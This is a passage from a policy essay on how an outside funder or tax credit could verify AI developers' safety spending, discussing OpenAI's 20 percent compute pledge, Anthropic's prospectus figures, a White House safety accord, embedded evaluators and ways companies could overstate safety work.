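Westover and Sheffield can also ignore activities that use little computing power, because these barely affect a limit on the total, but a funder matching safety spending can't ignore them, because they may account for much of the salaries it is asked to match. Small errors also matter more to the funder. If an auditor misclassifies 2 percent of a developer's computing power, a capability share of 60 percent changes only slightly, but a safety share of 4 percent rises or falls by half.

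### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment team" led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to use 20 percent of its computing power on safety research. Mint reports that within a year the team had been dissolved and both leaders had left. An outsider would have needed a record of how OpenAI used its computing power, and a rule for deciding which work counted as safety research, to find out whether the company had been keeping its promise.

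An outsider would also have needed to know what the 20 percent was a share of. Suppose a company can do 100 units of computing in the year it makes such a promise, and its capacity doubles every year. Over four years it does 1,500 units. If the promise covers all of that computing, safety research should get 300 units. If it covers only the original capacity, safety research gets 20 units a year, or 80 in all, about 5 percent of the total. The company could then claim to have kept its promise, while critics could claim it had delivered only about a quarter of what it owed.

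A match avoids this particular dispute because it pays on an amount of spending, not a share.

### What investors can see

Anthropic's stock market listing gave outsiders a new source of information about its spending, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, citing Reuters, reports that the draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. In the draft, the company acknowledged that this research competes with model development for limited money, computing power and skilled researchers. Anthropic filed a confidential draft in June 2026 and a public version on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

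The public prospectus put computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from*. Multiplying this by the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for safety gives $537 million, which is not a reliable estimate of its safety spending. The 6 percent applies only to research, and only to one week, while the $8.95 billion also covers running Claude for customers. The result also leaves out the salaries of safety staff.

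Dean and Larsen suggest that developers could eventually include their computing figures in financial disclosures, where false statements would expose them to legal liability. That liability would also help a matching funder by making it riskier to lie. The funder might get a further check if the law required developers to give investors and the tax authority the same safety figure. Developers want to report high safety spending to the tax authority to get a larger credit, but may prefer to show a low figure to investors who worry about costs. The blogger thezvi, for example, thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus plays down how willing the company is to bear real costs for safety. The check would be weaker for a developer that presents itself to customers and investors as the safest, since it would want to report a high figure to everyone.

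### What the promised audits would cover

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. According to AP, it provides for leading AI companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. An earlier AP report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, also lists an external auditor and a board committee. These terms concern how developers manage safety, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its protocols without asking what they cost or whether it would have followed them anyway.

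The government has not explained how it will monitor compliance with the accord. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord is no substitute for law and leaves companies a lot of freedom. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for testing and transparency that companies accepted under President Biden.

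Amodei wants a law that would go further. According to Diario TI, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block models that posed unacceptable risks. The government would learn more about danger from these tests than from a spending report. But it would learn little about costs, since a developer might pass a test after a week of work or a year.

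Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators comes closer to an audit of spending. These are outside experts who work inside the company, and Anthropic says they will monitor measurements such as how it divides its computing power. They could notice if a team's work didn't match its description, which an accountant might miss.

How much evaluators can check depends on their access. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that would be hard for a determined company to game. A claim for mixed safety work would pose the same problem, and an evaluator who couldn't see the team's code and data would have to rely on the company's description of the work.

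### When every team works on safety

Anthropic told the Bloomberg columnist that safety is part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". There are good reasons to organise a company this way. For example, Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its models' training data and environments to make the models better aligned, and the engineers who build these systems may be better placed to do this than a separate safety team.

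If safety work is spread out in this way, a match based on the pay of dedicated safety teams would leave out much of it. It would also give developers a reason to move people into separate safety teams, even if those people could do more good where they were.

The funder could instead let developers claim a share of every employee's time as safety spending. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees who cost $500,000 each, a payroll of $2 billion. If employees spend 10 percent of their time on safety, the developer can claim $200 million and receive a credit of $50 million. If it reports 15 percent, the credit rises to $75 million. To reject the extra $25 million, an auditor would have to show that the average employee spent two fewer hours a week on safety than the developer reported, and many employees could not estimate their own time that precisely.

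Slightly overestimating the time employees spend on safety costs the developer almost nothing, far less than the 25 cents it gains from each dollar it falsely reports. The developer can also use such estimates to get around a rule that requires spending to rise each year. If it raises the share of time it reports as safety work from 10 to 11 percent, its safety spending appears to grow by $20 million, even if nobody changes what they do.

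A funder could pay the same credit on all of a developer's work, so that nobody had to separate safety from the rest, but this would also subsidise capability research, with the dangers that Jensen and colleagues found in their race model. The funder could instead match only work that developers can separate out, such as a testing facility or a contract with an independent laboratory, which an auditor could check more easily. But if Anthropic's description of its own teams is right, two developers that care equally about safety could then report very different amounts because one uses outside contractors and the other uses its own engineers.
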